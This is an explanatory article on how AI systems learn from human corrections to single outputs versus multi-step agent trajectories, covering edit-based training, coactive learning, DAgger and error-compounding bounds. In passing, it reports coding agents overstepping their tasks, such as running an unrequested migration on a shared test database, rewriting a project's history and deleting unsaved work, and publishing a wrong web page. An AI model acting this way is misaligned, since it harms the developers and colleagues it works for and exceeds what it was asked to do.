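# What changes when human corrections target agent trajectories rather than single outputs

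## What counts as a correction, and the two cases compared

People correct AI systems in two ways. They can fix a finished output, such as by rewriting a sentence in a letter that a chatbot drafted, or they can intervene while the system is still carrying out a task. For example, a factory worker might push a robot arm onto a better path, or a programmer might stop a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) and tell it to take a different approach. Developers can use records of either kind of correction to train the system further. The methods for learning from the second kind come largely from robotics and from imitation learning, the study of how a machine can learn a task from a teacher's actions.

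Mid-task correction is now common. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers interrupted the agent in roughly one turn in twenty and objected to what it had done after nearly half of all turns.

### Correction among the kinds of feedback

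A correction is feedback that replaces or redirects what a system did. If an assistant drafts an email, a reader corrects the draft by changing it or by saying what to change. Giving the draft three stars out of five is a rating, choosing the better of two drafts expresses a preference, and writing the whole email for the assistant to imitate is a demonstration.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, sort these kinds of feedback by what the person intends and what the feedback refers to. Ratings and preferences evaluate, while corrections and demonstrations instruct. A demonstration stands on its own and usually covers a whole attempt at the task, whereas a correction refers to something the system has just done and usually covers a few steps of it. Every correction therefore implies a preference, since the person presumably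 thinks the new version is better than the old one, but it also includes the fix, which a preference alone does not.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, formalized the distinction. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, together with a rule that turns the chosen option into a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories shown. In a demonstration, they are all possible trajectories. The model case of a correction is a person pushing a robot off trajectory ξ by Δq at time t, where the options are all the displacements the person could have caused. Because the push specifies a change at only one moment, the rule fills in the rest of the trajectory. It finds the path closest to ξ that keeps the same start and end and passes through the displaced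 point at time t, with closeness measured so that the path bends smoothly. A rating has no such step. In the similar notation of *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), it pairs a trajectory with a number and leaves the trajectory unchanged.

Switching a robot off fits the scheme too. Jeon and colleagues treat "off" as the trajectory in which the robot does what it did up to that moment and then stays still. On this account, an interruption is a very small correction that replaces the rest of the attempt with nothing. In practice, people interrupt for many reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, which a language model sorted by motive. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to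 go on alone. Objections vary too, and Baumann and colleagues separate corrections from rejections and failure reports. A user who writes "the tests still fail" reports a problem without saying what the agent should do instead.

### Learner, teacher, policy, state

The learner is the system being corrected, and the teacher is whoever corrects it. The teacher is usually a person, but in many experiments with language models it is a stronger model. A policy is the learner's rule for picking an action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. The state is everything the next action depends on. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the state of the robot arm is the positions and velocities of its joints, and an action is a set of motor torques. A language-model agent sees only part of the computer or website it works on, so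 its policy has to rely on the history. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) writes that history as (g, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which lists the goal, then each observation and action in turn, up to the latest observation.

A task's horizon is the number of steps it takes. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the horizon to distinguish ordinary chatbot training from agent training. A chatbot receives a prompt, gives one response and stops, so its horizon is 1. An agent acts, observes the result and acts again.

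### Forms of correction

A teacher can correct a trajectory in at least five ways.

- In a takeover, the teacher takes control and acts for some steps before handing control back. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) cites HG-DAgger, a method in which a person steers the robot back whenever it drifts towards an unsafe situation. Developers take over from coding agents as well. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found 16,118 episodes in 20,574 real sessions where a developer's objection revealed that the agent had gone wrong. The logs show how 1,504 of these ended, and in 5.5% of those the developer reverted, patched or finished the work by hand. The true share is probably higher, because such work often leaves no trace in the conversation.
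- A physical push is briefer, and the robot goes on moving under its own control. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) draws the line by extent: guiding the arm through the entire task is a demonstration, while pushing, pulling or twisting it to fix part of the motion is a correction.
- Relabelling leaves the attempt alone. The learner runs, and the teacher then states what it should have done in the states it visited. This is the procedure of DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm that *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies to document search.
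- A spoken or typed redirection changes the instructions during the run. Metz and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose owner says, "Please stop the current action and use the vacuum cleaner first". For web agents, *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) distinguishes messages that add to the request, revise it or retract part of it.
- An edit to the plan comes before the action it concerns. Losey and colleagues mention earlier work in which people adjusted a robot's waypoints, the points its arm was to pass through, while the robot was not moving. A developer who strikes an item from a coding agent's to-do list is doing much the same.

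Corrections also differ in how much they specify. A takeover shows the learner an exact action. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* notes that in other schemes the person gives only a direction of improvement, such as "further left", and the learner has to work out how far to go.

### Three cases

A person asks an assistant to draft a message to a client. She moves the proposed meeting from Thursday to Friday, cuts an apology, and sends the message herself.

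A robot arm is carrying a full cup of coffee from a cabinet to a table, and its path crosses an open laptop. The person sitting there pushes the arm to one side and lets go, and the arm completes the delivery. (Losey and colleagues use a similar scene, with a mug that the robot tilts or carries too high.)

A developer gives a coding agent a 40-step task that includes letting one database column accept empty values. A one-line change would be enough, but at step 9 the agent chooses a full migration, a scripted restructuring of the database. During steps 10 to 13 it writes the scripts, adapts other code to the new structure and runs the migration on the whole team's shared test database. At step 14 the developer notices and stops it. Tang and colleagues report a real agent that inflated a small database change in this way.

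### Five differences

The email assistant starts its next request with nothing carried over from the last one. For the coding agent, every state from step 10 onwards contains the choice made at step 9, and the later work only makes sense given that choice. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* describes the same effect in a system that searches for documents over several rounds, where a wrong passage picked early stays in the query for all later rounds. A learner's own choices can thus lead it into situations that its training examples never covered, a mismatch known as covariate shift.

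The edit to the email shows exactly what was wrong, because it replaces "Thursday" with "Friday". The developer's message arrives at step 14, but step 14 may have been sensible given steps 9 to 13. A learner that took the message as a judgment on its latest action would then learn the wrong lesson. Tang and colleagues had to read each session as a whole for this reason, since an objection in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. Working out which steps were at fault is called credit assignment.

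The two cases also differ in how much timing matters. An edit to the email draft means the same whether its author makes it now or after lunch. A push on the robot arm protects the laptop only if it comes before the cup gets there, and its timing is evidence of what the person noticed and how much she was willing to tolerate. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, therefore define a correction as both a decision to intervene and a change to the motion, and argue that most earlier work used only the change. Their data come from 120 people who watched a robot arm fit blocks into matching holes and could intervene at any time. The participants intervened 3,585 times in 7,435 episodes, often when the motion was nearly over.

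By the time a person corrects an agent, it may also have changed things outside its own output. Deleting the apology from the draft removes it completely, but telling the coding agent to drop the migration leaves the shared database in its new form, and perhaps a colleague's work broken. The problem is worse for robots, because a failure may damage an object or leave the robot somewhere from which it cannot continue its plan, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*. The damage from coding agents is mostly modest. Tang and colleagues judged that in about nine in ten of their episodes, the only harm to the developer was wasted effort and lost trust. The agent damaged the system in 1,372 episodes. Three quarters of these affected the code or task in hand, and most of the others affected the wider project, as when an agent put the wrong page on a live website.

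Finally, most steps get no comment. Someone who changes two places in a short email has probably read the rest and found it acceptable. But the developer has objected only once in 14 steps, and may not have looked at the first eight. Metz and colleagues observe that where people are free to comment or not, a learner can treat silence as agreement, though it is less clear whether it should. Several methods reviewed in *Correct Me if I am Wrong* discard the uncorrected steps. Others train on them as examples of good behaviour, which is risky when the teacher is not an expert and may have missed a mistake.

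### A written answer is also a sequence

A language model writes the email one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the email is less of a single act than this comparison implies. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) treats this as an ordinary sequential decision process. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and each action adds its token to the end of the state. It is also legitimate to treat the entire response as one action, and *From r to Q* (2024) uses both descriptions. Counted in tokens, a 200-word email has a horizon of a few hundred steps, well beyond the coding agent's 40.

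Some of the five differences therefore shrink, and to that extent the contrast between outputs and trajectories is one of degree. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that a model that learned from reference texts but must continue its own can drift into contexts its training did not cover. The remedy there is to relabel within a single answer. The learner writes, and a teacher, in this case another model, supplies a better continuation at each point the learner reached. Early errors in a text can also cause later ones. A false premise in the second line may spoil a conclusion whose own reasoning is sound, and an editor who fixes only the conclusion leaves the source of the error unmarked.

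When a model writes a draft, each token fully determines the next state, so the model has no outside dynamics to discover. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses this point to support the one-action description. Zhang and colleagues divide an agent's actions into text, which leaves the environment unchanged, and tool calls, which either fetch new information or change something. Anyone can therefore return a draft to any earlier state by deleting tokens, as often as they like and with almost no effort, but physical changes such as spilt coffee cannot be undone this way. The coding agent's actions are only partly reversible, because version control can restore its files but cannot recall a message it has sent to someone outside.

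Irreversible actions are rare so far. Anthropic examined almost a million tool calls by agents built on its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. But a small rate adds up over a long task. If such actions were spread evenly, which they surely are not, about one in four 40-step tasks would contain at least one. Most would do no harm. Tang and colleagues counted only 11 episodes with damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work. They attribute the low number partly to developers who were watching and objected in time. The email can be undone only while it is a draft, since Anthropic gives an agent sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

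## How a correction to a single output is used

Let x be the request, y the assistant's draft, and y′ the version the person sends. In the client email, she moves the meeting and drops the apology to produce y′. If she changes nothing, y′ equals y.

Records of user edits accumulate wherever people use writing or coding assistants. People make these edits because they need the text themselves, as Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) note in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, whereas developers usually have to pay annotators to compare two answers. They model each request as drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the previous draft.

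### Training on the pair

The simplest way to use the pair is to treat y′ as the right answer. Training adjusts the policy π to maximize the average of log π(y′ | x) over all recorded edits, and ignores y.

With enough data, a policy trained on edits reproduces the old model's drafts after one round of editing, so its quality depends on the edits. Under Misra and colleagues' assumptions, if the editor has at least a probability γ of producing the ideal text from any draft, one round of editing leaves at most a fraction 1 − γ of the original distance between the model and the ideal policy. For an editor with γ = 0.2, who perhaps tidies one thing per draft, up to 80% of the distance may remain, and collecting more edits of the same kind will not remove it.

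Preference training asks less of the edit, since y′ only has to be better than y and can still be mediocre. The usual model gives every output a score r and makes the probability of preferring y′ a logistic function of the difference in scores:

P(y′ preferred to y | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y′) − r(x, y)]))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. A popular method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), does this without a separate scoring model. It sets r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model before training, and the constant β controls how far π may drift from π₀. Training therefore raises the score of y′ relative to y by making y′ more probable, relative to y, than it was under π₀.

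Developers normally apply the logistic formula to two answers that a model produced independently, but a person makes y′ by editing y. Misra and colleagues prove that the formula still holds if editors satisfy a balance condition, in which they turn y into y′ more often than y′ into y by a factor equal to the probability of y′ divided by that of y under the ideal policy. Nobody knows how closely real editors meet this condition.

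Misra and colleagues used a language model as the editor and gave it a hidden list of preferences, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". A thorough editor enforced the whole list every time, while a partial editor picked only a few items to enforce. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on thousands of these edits, then measured how much editing its new drafts still needed from a thorough editor, as a proportion of the draft's length.

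| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| y′ as target | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| y′ preferred to y | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

On summaries, training on the edited output y′ as a target cut the editing needed almost in half when the edits were thorough, but barely reduced it when they were partial. Preference training worked better with partial edits, but with thorough edits of summaries it did worse than no training, possibly because the resulting policies tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Neither method is reliable by itself, and combining them helped a great deal on summaries but not on emails.

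### Inferring a lasting preference

Both kinds of training change the model's weights, which is expensive to do separately for millions of users. A cheaper approach is to work out what the person likes, write it down and add it to later prompts. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) called this framework PRELUDE in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* and proposed an algorithm for it, CIPHER. When a request arrives, CIPHER looks up the most similar earlier requests, and a language model merges the preferences noted for them into one description, which goes into the prompt. The person then edits the resulting draft. CIPHER stores the description it just used if the edit is small, but if the edit is large, the language model compares the draft y with the edited version y′ and writes a new description that would explain the change.

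In the main tests, GPT-4 simulated a user whose hidden preferences depended on the kind of document, such as bullet points for an encyclopedia article and playful storytelling for a news report. Over 200 rounds, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing from about 48,300 tokens to 33,000 for summaries and from 31,100 to 8,400 for emails. Two simpler methods that inferred a single preference for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning at all.

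A successor method, PROSE, learns from texts that users wrote themselves. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), which introduced the method, argues that people edit only inadequate drafts, so edits don't show whether a draft was good or excellent. The first draft also limits how good the edited text can become.

A more basic doubt is whether results from simulated users hold for people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested simplified versions of two such methods, first with GPT-4o as the editor and then with 30 people. With GPT-4o, both methods beat the baseline after a single edited example. With people, putting earlier edits into the prompt did not significantly improve results. Keeping a running list of inferred preferences did, but the eight participants in that group seem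 to have just deleted sentences, and Gröner and Chiou did not trust the result. The study was small, used a model from 2024 and left out CIPHER's search for similar requests, so it is weak evidence against the best current systems. But it is a reason to be careful with gains measured only on simulated editors, including most of those above.

### Missing reasons and mixed changes

The running lists in that study also show how the inference fails. One entry correctly recorded that the user had shortened the summary a lot but gave no lengths, so later summaries did not get shorter. The lists also contained very little about which parts people had removed or why.

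An edit comes without its reason. Someone who changes Thursday to Friday may dislike Thursdays, may have another appointment that week, or may know that the client is away. Each reason calls for a different draft next time, and the text alone may not be enough to tell which one is right. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) took edit requests from logs of real ChatGPT conversations and had models predict them. The best model's five guesses included the actual request in 47% of cases, but only 18% when the request contained information that was not in the conversation. For example, one user wanted an email about a training session to mention that the session could be held during the team's regular Monday meeting.

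A single edit can also combine several changes. Cutting the apology from the client email makes it shorter as well as less apologetic, and the same edit moved the meeting. Some changes may also be unnecessary. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) asked ten people, most of them translation students, to rewrite some English-to-German machine translations of TED talks and only mark the wrong words in others. (Marking rates individual words rather than correcting them, but it shows exactly where the fault is.) Rewriting took about five times as long as marking. It also made the same system look much worse, since the annotators changed more than twice as many words as they marked. They left 26% of sentences alone when marking and only 0.3% when rewriting. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute part of this difference to over-editing, in which annotators reword translations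 that were already adequate.

The annotators missed errors too. The program name "cadnano" had come out as "Caboano", and they left it uncorrected. A system that trains on y′ as a target would learn the needless rewording and the wrong name along with the real fixes.

Markings can't simply replace rewrites, because they can't show that a word is missing or that the order is wrong. Annotators also agreed less on markings than on rewrites, scoring 0.20 and 0.54 respectively on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kreutzer and colleagues still improved the translation system with either kind of data.

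### Coactive learning

If edits are partial and sometimes careless, how much can a learner get from them? Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, showed that each edit only has to make the output somewhat better. They assume that the person values an output according to U(x, y) = w\*·φ(x, y). Here φ is a list of measurable features, such as the number of sentences, and w\* is the weight she gives to each. The learner does not know w\*. In round t it presents the output that scores highest under its current estimate wₜ, receives the improved version and updates the estimate:

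wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ(xₜ, y′ₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ)

Suppose the only features are the number of apologies and the number of sentences. The client email goes from one apology and eight sentences to no apologies and seven sentences, so both weights fall by one. The learner will now rank shorter emails higher, although the person may not have minded the length. If she later adds a sentence to another draft, the weight on length rises again and the weight on apologies stays the same. The learner can thus separate mixed changes over several edits, as long as they do not always occur together.

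The guarantee depends on how much each edit achieves. Let y\* be the best possible output for x. The difference U(x, y\*) − U(x, y) is the learner's regret in that round. An edit is α-informative if it closes at least a fraction α of that gap, and a slack term ξ measures by how much it falls short:

U(x, y′) − U(x, y) ≥ α[U(x, y\*) − U(x, y)] − ξ

If no feature list φ is longer than R as a vector, then after T rounds

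average regret ≤ 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T) + (1 / (αT)) Σ ξₜ

The first term shrinks towards zero over successive rounds, but the second does not if the edits keep falling short of the standard, for instance because the person regularly makes drafts worse. Someone whose edits close half as much of the gap must make four times as many for the first term to reach the same value. The learner does not need the value of α.

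The proof first bounds the length of w. The learner presented y because it scored at least as high as y′ under the current weights, so one update can add at most 4R² to the squared length of w. After T rounds, w is no longer than 2R√T. Each update also increases w\*·w by the utility gained from the edit, so the total gain from all edits cannot exceed 2R√T‖w\*‖. By the definition of α, the total regret cannot be much larger than that gain divided by α. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general.

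To check whether people really provide improvements, the researchers used existing records of 16 students' Google searches. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list, then used other people's relevance judgments to compare the new ranking with the original. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. For most of the rest, the clicks had not changed the ranking.

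### Robot paths as single outputs

The output in coactive learning can be a robot arm's path as well as a text or a list. *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to a robot arm at a grocery checkout. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) added household chores, for a total of 51 tasks.

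The input x describes the task and the objects nearby, with labels such as fragile, sharp, liquid or electronic. A planner generates possible paths, and the learner ranks them by w·φ. The features include how close the carried object comes to the others, how far it tilts and how the arm bends. The person watches the top paths in a simulator. She can pick a better one from the list, or she can move a waypoint, either on a screen or by guiding the real arm. If the robot is about to carry a knife past a vase of flowers, she might move the middle waypoint away from the vase. The update then compares the features of the whole new path with those of the whole old one.

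Jain and colleagues scored the rankings against experts' ratings of the paths, with 1 as a perfect score. For the top three paths, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback, their method scored 0.83 on checkout tasks and 0.78 on household tasks. Hand-written rules scored 0.57 and 0.48, and a rival method scored 0.46 and 0.55. The rival method treated every correction as the ideal path, so it had much the same problem as target training on partial edits. In a user study, five people each trained the checkout robot on ten tasks, taking about five and a half minutes per task.

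A path is a trajectory, but here the person corrects it as a single output, as she would an email. She sees the whole path before the robot moves, can watch it again, and can decide on a correction without risking a spill. The path the robot proposes also doesn't affect which task it gets next. Much of this no longer applies when someone pushes an arm that is already moving, though later work infers preferences from such pushes too.

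The update rule carries over to single steps. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives it, with the same rate, as a special case of a more general scheme for robots, in which a teacher corrects the action chosen in a given state. But the regret in Shivaswamy and Joachims' guarantee compares each output only with the best one for the same input, so an output would incur no penalty for making the next round's input worse. This measure is appropriate for separate emails, but not for the coding agent's migration.

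### Repeated revision of one output

Some of this dependence appears as soon as a person asks for a second revision. The correction then goes directly to the model as a message, and the model's earlier attempts usually stay in the conversation.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow such messages when the feedback is complete and correct. A program checked each draft against requirements such as an exact word count or a list of forbidden words, and reported every remaining violation. The model could revise its draft up to eight times. Average success over three kinds of requirement ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest of the 19 models, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Exact feedback was almost always enough for the strongest models, at least where a program can check the result. The study did not test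 matters of taste or incomplete feedback, which are common when people do the correcting.

Worse first drafts only partly explain why the weaker models failed. When four small models revised identical drafts to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than the other three. Many failures were loops, and 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of requirement, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft.

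To test whether the earlier conversation kept models in these loops, Jiang and colleagues deleted it and left the current draft and feedback unchanged. On the word-count tasks, this made two small models 42 and 49 points more likely to produce something new on the next attempt, but raised their final success rates by only 11 and 5 points. With other models and requirements, the deletion sometimes made repetition more likely. A model's next attempt therefore depended partly on its earlier drafts, even when the current draft and the correction were the same.

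Something similar happens when a user explains a request bit by bit. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) cites tests by Laban and colleagues in which fifteen models performed on average 39% worse than when they got the same information in a single prompt. The models often guessed at missing details early and then held to their guesses. Chen and colleagues trained five smaller models to answer at the end of such a conversation, with their own earlier replies still in it, as they would have answered the single prompt. On maths problems, this restored them to between 92% and 100% of their single-prompt accuracy.

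## Why errors compound over a task, and what corrections along the way repair

In a multi-step task, each action helps determine the state in which the agent chooses the next one, so an early mistake can do far more damage than the same mistake in a single email.

### How one error leads to more

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a policy for such a task. A teacher performs the task repeatedly while developers record the state and the teacher's action at each step. They then train the policy to predict the teacher's action from the state. The recordings contain only states that the teacher reached.

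Suppose the teacher always carries the coffee at least 20 centimetres from the laptop. The trained policy copies this closely, but on one run it drifts a few centimetres too near. No demonstration passes through that position, a problem known as covariate shift, so the policy has to extrapolate and its next action is more likely to be wrong. That action moves the arm even further from the demonstrated positions, and the policy becomes less reliable still.

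More demonstrations of the same kind may not help much, because skilled teachers seldom go wrong and so seldom show how to recover. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 3.68% of episodes in a sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, contained a recovery, in which the robot returns to an earlier, familiar state after something has gone wrong.

A learner that recovers from its errors can lose far fewer steps than one that doesn't. Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of erring at each of 100 steps. If it never recovers, it loses every step from its first error onwards. The chance that it has erred by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and summing this over the 100 steps gives an average loss of about 37 steps. If it recovers immediately, it loses only the steps on which it errs, an average of 100 × 0.01, or one step.

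| Chance of error per step | Steps in the task | Average loss if the learner never recovers | Average loss if each error costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 19 | 0.2 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the loss for a learner that never recovers, but only doubles it for one that recovers immediately.

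Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general result. Let H be the horizon, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the teacher's action in the states the teacher visits. Then

extra cost compared with the teacher ≤ H²ε

A task with H steps has H chances for a first error, and each can spoil up to H steps. For some tasks, the extra loss actually grows with the square of H.

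### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the teacher's advice in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a first policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the data.
4. Train a new policy on all the data so far, and go back to step 2.

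After the last round, the developer keeps the policy that did best in validation. The teacher can also choose some of the actions during the early rounds, since a poor first policy may reach states that a better one never would. Ross and colleagues found that letting the learner choose every action after the first round often worked best.

The guarantee now depends on errors in the learner's own states. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the teacher's action there, and let μ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. Then

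extra cost compared with the teacher ≤ μHε

To see why, imagine that the learner acts for the first t steps and the teacher does the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the result only if the learner picks a different action from the teacher at that step. This happens with probability ε on average, and it worsens the result by at most μ. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes H such moves, so the total worsening is at most μHε.

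DAgger finds a policy that comes close to this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH. Here, ε is the lowest average error that any available policy could have achieved on all the states collected. It may be higher than the error of behaviour cloning on the teacher's states, because the learner must handle a wider range of states. The proof also requires a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

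DAgger assumes that the teacher's advice stays the same during training, but a person supervising an unfamiliar task may get better at it. *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (Balakrishna, Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2020) extended the theory to teachers whose advice changes. Its guarantee compares the learner with the policy that best matches the teacher's final advice, even though the learner trained only on the earlier advice.

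### Recoverability

The quantity μ measures recoverability, and a small μ means that mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define it in terms of reward. Let Qₕ(s, a) be the expected reward from step h to the end of the task if the learner takes action a in state s and the teacher acts from then on. If π\* is the teacher's policy, then

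μ = max over s, a and h of [Qₕ(s, π\*(s)) − Qₕ(s, a)]₊

where the + means that negative differences count as zero.

Recoverability depends on the task and the teacher, not on the learner's ability. The learner in the worked case might lose 37 steps because it has never seen how to recover. If a teacher could correct the error immediately, μ is 1, and advice in the states the learner reaches could reduce the loss to about one step, provided the error rate there is also 1%. If the first error soaks the laptop, even a perfect teacher cannot recover. Then μ can be as large as H, and DAgger's bound has the same H² factor as behaviour cloning's.

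The coding agent's database migration shows how the difficulty of repairing a mistake can change within a task. If a teacher took over immediately after the agent chose the migration at step 9, the teacher would lose almost nothing. Once the agent runs the migration on the shared database a few steps later, the mistake is much harder to fix. Since μ is a maximum over all states and actions, one irreversible action is enough to make it large for the whole task, even if nearly every other mistake is harmless.

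### Whether interaction is needed

The error bounds μHε for DAgger and H²ε for behaviour cloning take the error rate ε as given, without accounting for how many demonstrations are needed to reach it. Foster and colleagues worked out that number and concluded that comparing the two bounds, which favours DAgger, had made behaviour cloning look worse than it was.

They assume that the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, and that the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the teacher's. Training minimizes the log loss, the sum of −log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs, which is the same objective as training on an edited text as the target. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, then after n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

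J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where J is the expected total reward. The horizon does not appear except through R. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, where the standard analysis of behaviour cloning gave H². DAgger's corresponding bound is proportional to μH, so when μ is 1 or more it has no advantage.

The proof uses the share of runs that contain any error. A learner and a teacher who start in the same state visit the same states until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whether one follows the teacher's states or the learner's, so covariate shift does not affect it. A run with a disagreement loses at most R. With log-loss training, the share of such runs falls in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are. This is consistent with the worked case, in which 63% of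 runs contain an error. A learner with that error rate still loses 37 steps, but according to the theorem, longer tasks do not require more demonstrations to reduce the 63%.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can do better in general. For any n and H, there is a task with two states, two actions and μ = 1 on which every algorithm, with or without interaction, loses at least a constant times H/n. Suppose one run in n takes place entirely in an unusual situation, such as a dark room, where each wrong action wastes one step. After n runs, whether as demonstrations or with the teacher's labels, a learner has a fair chance of never having seen the dark room, and it may then get every step wrong there.

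The result has an exception when the learner uses a separate policy for each step, with no shared parameters. DAgger can then still improve on behaviour cloning by replacing R with μ. This rarely applies, because almost all practical systems use one network for every step. The result also assumes that the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, which people do not. Foster and colleagues show that with less consistent teachers, losses shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, but interaction still does not help in general. They accept that interaction has often helped in practice, perhaps because no available policy matches the teacher exactly.

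In the experiments, a trained network was the teacher for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and for an Atari game. When total reward was rescaled to remove the effect of task length, behaviour cloning did no worse on longer tasks, and in the Atari game it did slightly better.

### Counting labels instead of runs

In their comparison, Foster and colleagues count a run in which the teacher labels every state the same as a demonstration. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue that the teacher's effort should be measured by the number of states labeled. Their algorithm, Stagger, runs the current policy on the task, has the teacher give the action for only one randomly chosen state from that run, and updates the policy before the next run.

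They make the same assumptions about the teacher and the set of policies. After N labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, Stagger's policy satisfies

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ μH · [log|Π| + 2 log(1/δ)] / N

Suppose that one interactive label costs C times as much as one state-action pair in a demonstration. The money spent on N labels would then pay for CN/H full demonstrations. With that many demonstrations, Foster and colleagues' bound gives a loss of about RH · log|Π| / (CN). Stagger therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. In a 100-step task where each step earns up to 1 and the teacher can recover from any mistake by losing at most one step's reward, this threshold is 100, so a label could cost many times more than a demonstrated step and still be worth buying. If a mistake can lose 50 steps' reward, the threshold falls to 2.

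| Method | What the teacher supplies | Bound on lost reward, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, standard analysis | n demonstrations | RH · log\|Π\| / n |
| DAgger | labels on n whole runs | μH · log\|Π\| / n |
| Behaviour cloning with log loss | n demonstrations | R · log\|Π\| / n |
| Stagger | N single labels | μH · log\|Π\| / N |

The two theorems are compatible because Stagger spreads its labels over many more runs. In the dark room example, a teacher who labels n full runs gives nH labels but may never see the room. Stagger would use the same nH labels on nH separate runs and would almost certainly find it. The gain in that example comes from the variety of runs, and labeling one step in each of many teacher-controlled runs would also have worked. Li and Zhang also assume that running the learner takes no time or effort. That is reasonable in a simulator, but less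 so for a robot that someone has to watch and reset after every attempt.

Li and Zhang tested Stagger on four simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with tasks of 1,000 steps and a trained network as the teacher. On several of the tasks, Stagger matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels. It helped less on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper, than on the harder ones. These robots have continuous actions, which the theory does not cover, so the experiments support the general idea more than the exact threshold.

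Most real systems combine both kinds of data, starting with demonstrations and adding corrections later. Li and Zhang give an example in which this works far better than either kind alone. A car drives along the edge of a cliff, where one wrong action sends it over permanently. Occasionally it moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area that the teacher never visits. A learner trained only on demonstrations gets stuck in the rest area because nobody has shown it how to leave. A learner that starts with no demonstrations keeps going over the cliff before it can learn much else. With both, the learner can use demonstrations to learn to drive along the edge, then ask the teacher a few questions to learn how to leave the rest area.

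In the MuJoCo tests, when interactive labels cost twice as much as demonstrated steps, combining the labels with a suitable number of demonstrations worked better than using either alone.

### Continuous actions

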